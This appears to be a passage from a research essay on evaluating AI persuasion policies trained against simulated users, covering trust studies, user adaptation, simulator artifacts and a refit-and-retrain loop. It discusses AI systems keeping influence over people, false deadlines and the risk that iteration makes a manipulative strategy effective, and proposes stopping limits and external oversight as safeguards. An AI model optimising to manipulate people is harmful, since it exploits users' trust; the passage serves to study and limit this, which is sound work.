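A strategy that keeps influencing people can make them trust it less. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026), 30 people drove through 20 merges with each of three controllers for the other car. Drivers increasingly took advantage of a transparent car that tended to yield. An unpredictable car kept its influence, but its median trust rating was 2 out of 7, compared with 5 for the transparent car. A car that switched between the two styles influenced drivers about as much as the unpredictable one and had a median trust rating of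 3. Customers who distrust a service can leave it, so a strategy that keeps working in an experiment could still fail commercially.

People may adapt more slowly in conversation than on the road, where a driver who refuses to yield soon sees what happens. A customer may never learn that a deadline was false. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that participants in persuasion studies are often meeting the AI system for the first time. With repeated use, people might become sceptical of an assistant where it performs badly, or come to rely on it regardless. Data from *Talk2AI* (2026), in which 770 Italian adults had four waves of conversations with AI, could help to test this.

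People may also resist more when they know how a system works. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who had role-played the training of a language model were less likely to be persuaded by AI, with an odds ratio of 0.58 (p = 0.045). That would lower a 50% persuasion rate to about 37%.

To detect adaptation, researchers can have some participants return for several sessions and recruit newcomers for the final one. If only the newcomers respond to the policy, the returning participants have probably adapted. Fading differs from adaptation because the effect shrinks without another encounter. The follow-up surveys by Hackenburg and colleagues measured fading, so they don't show how people would respond to a second attempt.

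### Confirming an artifact

Researchers cannot establish an artifact just by ruling out the other reasons, because they may have missed one. They can look for direct evidence by cutting off each human transcript just after the tactic and applying the teacher-forced probe. These transcripts contain the learned policy's own messages, unlike the records available for screening.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares real and simulated users by grouping similar behaviours into clusters. A cluster with many simulated responses and few human ones would be a good place to look for an artifact of the simulation.

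Testing the policy on another simulator can also help, as Dezfouli and colleagues did when they swapped adversaries. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained one assistant with a language model playing a user and another with a model fitted to real users' messages. Language models scored the simulated conversations from 0 to 100. In a separate study, 283 people compared the assistants on writing tasks.

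| Tested with | Untrained assistant | Trained on role-played user | Trained on fitted user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-played user, score | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fitted user, score | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| People, wins against untrained assistant | – | 51% | 58% |

The assistant trained on the role-played user gained 20 points with that user and 12 with the fitted user, but had no detectable gain with people. The smaller gain with the fitted user was a warning sign, but a developer could still have taken 12 points as proof of success.

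Some of the gap may come from the scoring, since language models and people can judge an assistant by different criteria. But the same models scored both assistants during training, so the scoring alone doesn't explain why only one of them improved for people. The experiment was about helpfulness, so the results may differ for influence.

### Refitting, retraining and testing again

Once researchers find an error in the simulator, they can correct it with the human data. Abeyruwan and colleagues did this with their table tennis robot. They first recorded a person hitting balls across the table and used the range of positions and speeds to simulate that player. After training in simulation, the robot practised with the real player. The researchers then added the player's new shots to the data, updated the simulation and trained the robot again.

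The researchers went through three rounds. They decided when to stop by checking how much the model of the player changed between rounds, and it changed much less the second time. In blind tests, rallies with the final robot were about 70% longer for beginners and 175% longer for intermediate players than rallies with a robot that had the same amount of human practice but only one round of simulation. The single advanced player did better with the one-round robot. Four of the five players had co-written the paper.

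For beginner and intermediate players, a robot whose simulation training used only a later model of the player did about as well as the repeatedly retrained robot, after 35% as much practice with people. So most of the benefit probably came from the better model rather than the repeated retraining.

For an influence strategy, the loop could work as follows:

1. Write down the purpose and the result that will end the loop.
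2. Refit the simulated users on conversations from both the learned policy and the comparison condition, but set some participants' data aside.
3. Check that the refitted users reproduce the human effect in the data set aside. If people adapted, the data should include their later encounters.
4. Retrain the policy from the original system and predict its effect on people.
5. Freeze the policy and test it on fresh participants.

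New participants are necessary because earlier ones may have adapted or learned the study's purpose, and their replies have already shaped the simulator. Without a new human test, a simulator can look better just because researchers adjusted it to fit known results, as may have happened with DiPS.

Researchers should also report every round and correct for the number of tests, since each one is another chance of a false positive.

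The main hazard is that each round can make the policy better at influencing people. The refitted simulator represents more accurately what makes people give in, and retraining optimises the policy against that simulator. In the robot experiments, for example, once the researchers understood how drivers adapted, they built a car that kept its influence over them. If the original strategy was manipulative and failed, the loop could make it effective.

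If researchers only want to know whether the simulator gave a false warning, they can skip retraining the policy. They can refit the simulated users, run the old policy on them unchanged, and check whether its effect is now as weak as it was on the people whose data they left out of the refit.

If researchers need to retrain the policy, perhaps to find out whether a better simulator would reveal a real danger, their plan should include a maximum number of rounds and a level of influence on participants at which they will stop immediately. Someone outside the team should enforce both limits. The researchers should also restrict access to the retrained policy and test it only on harmless choices.
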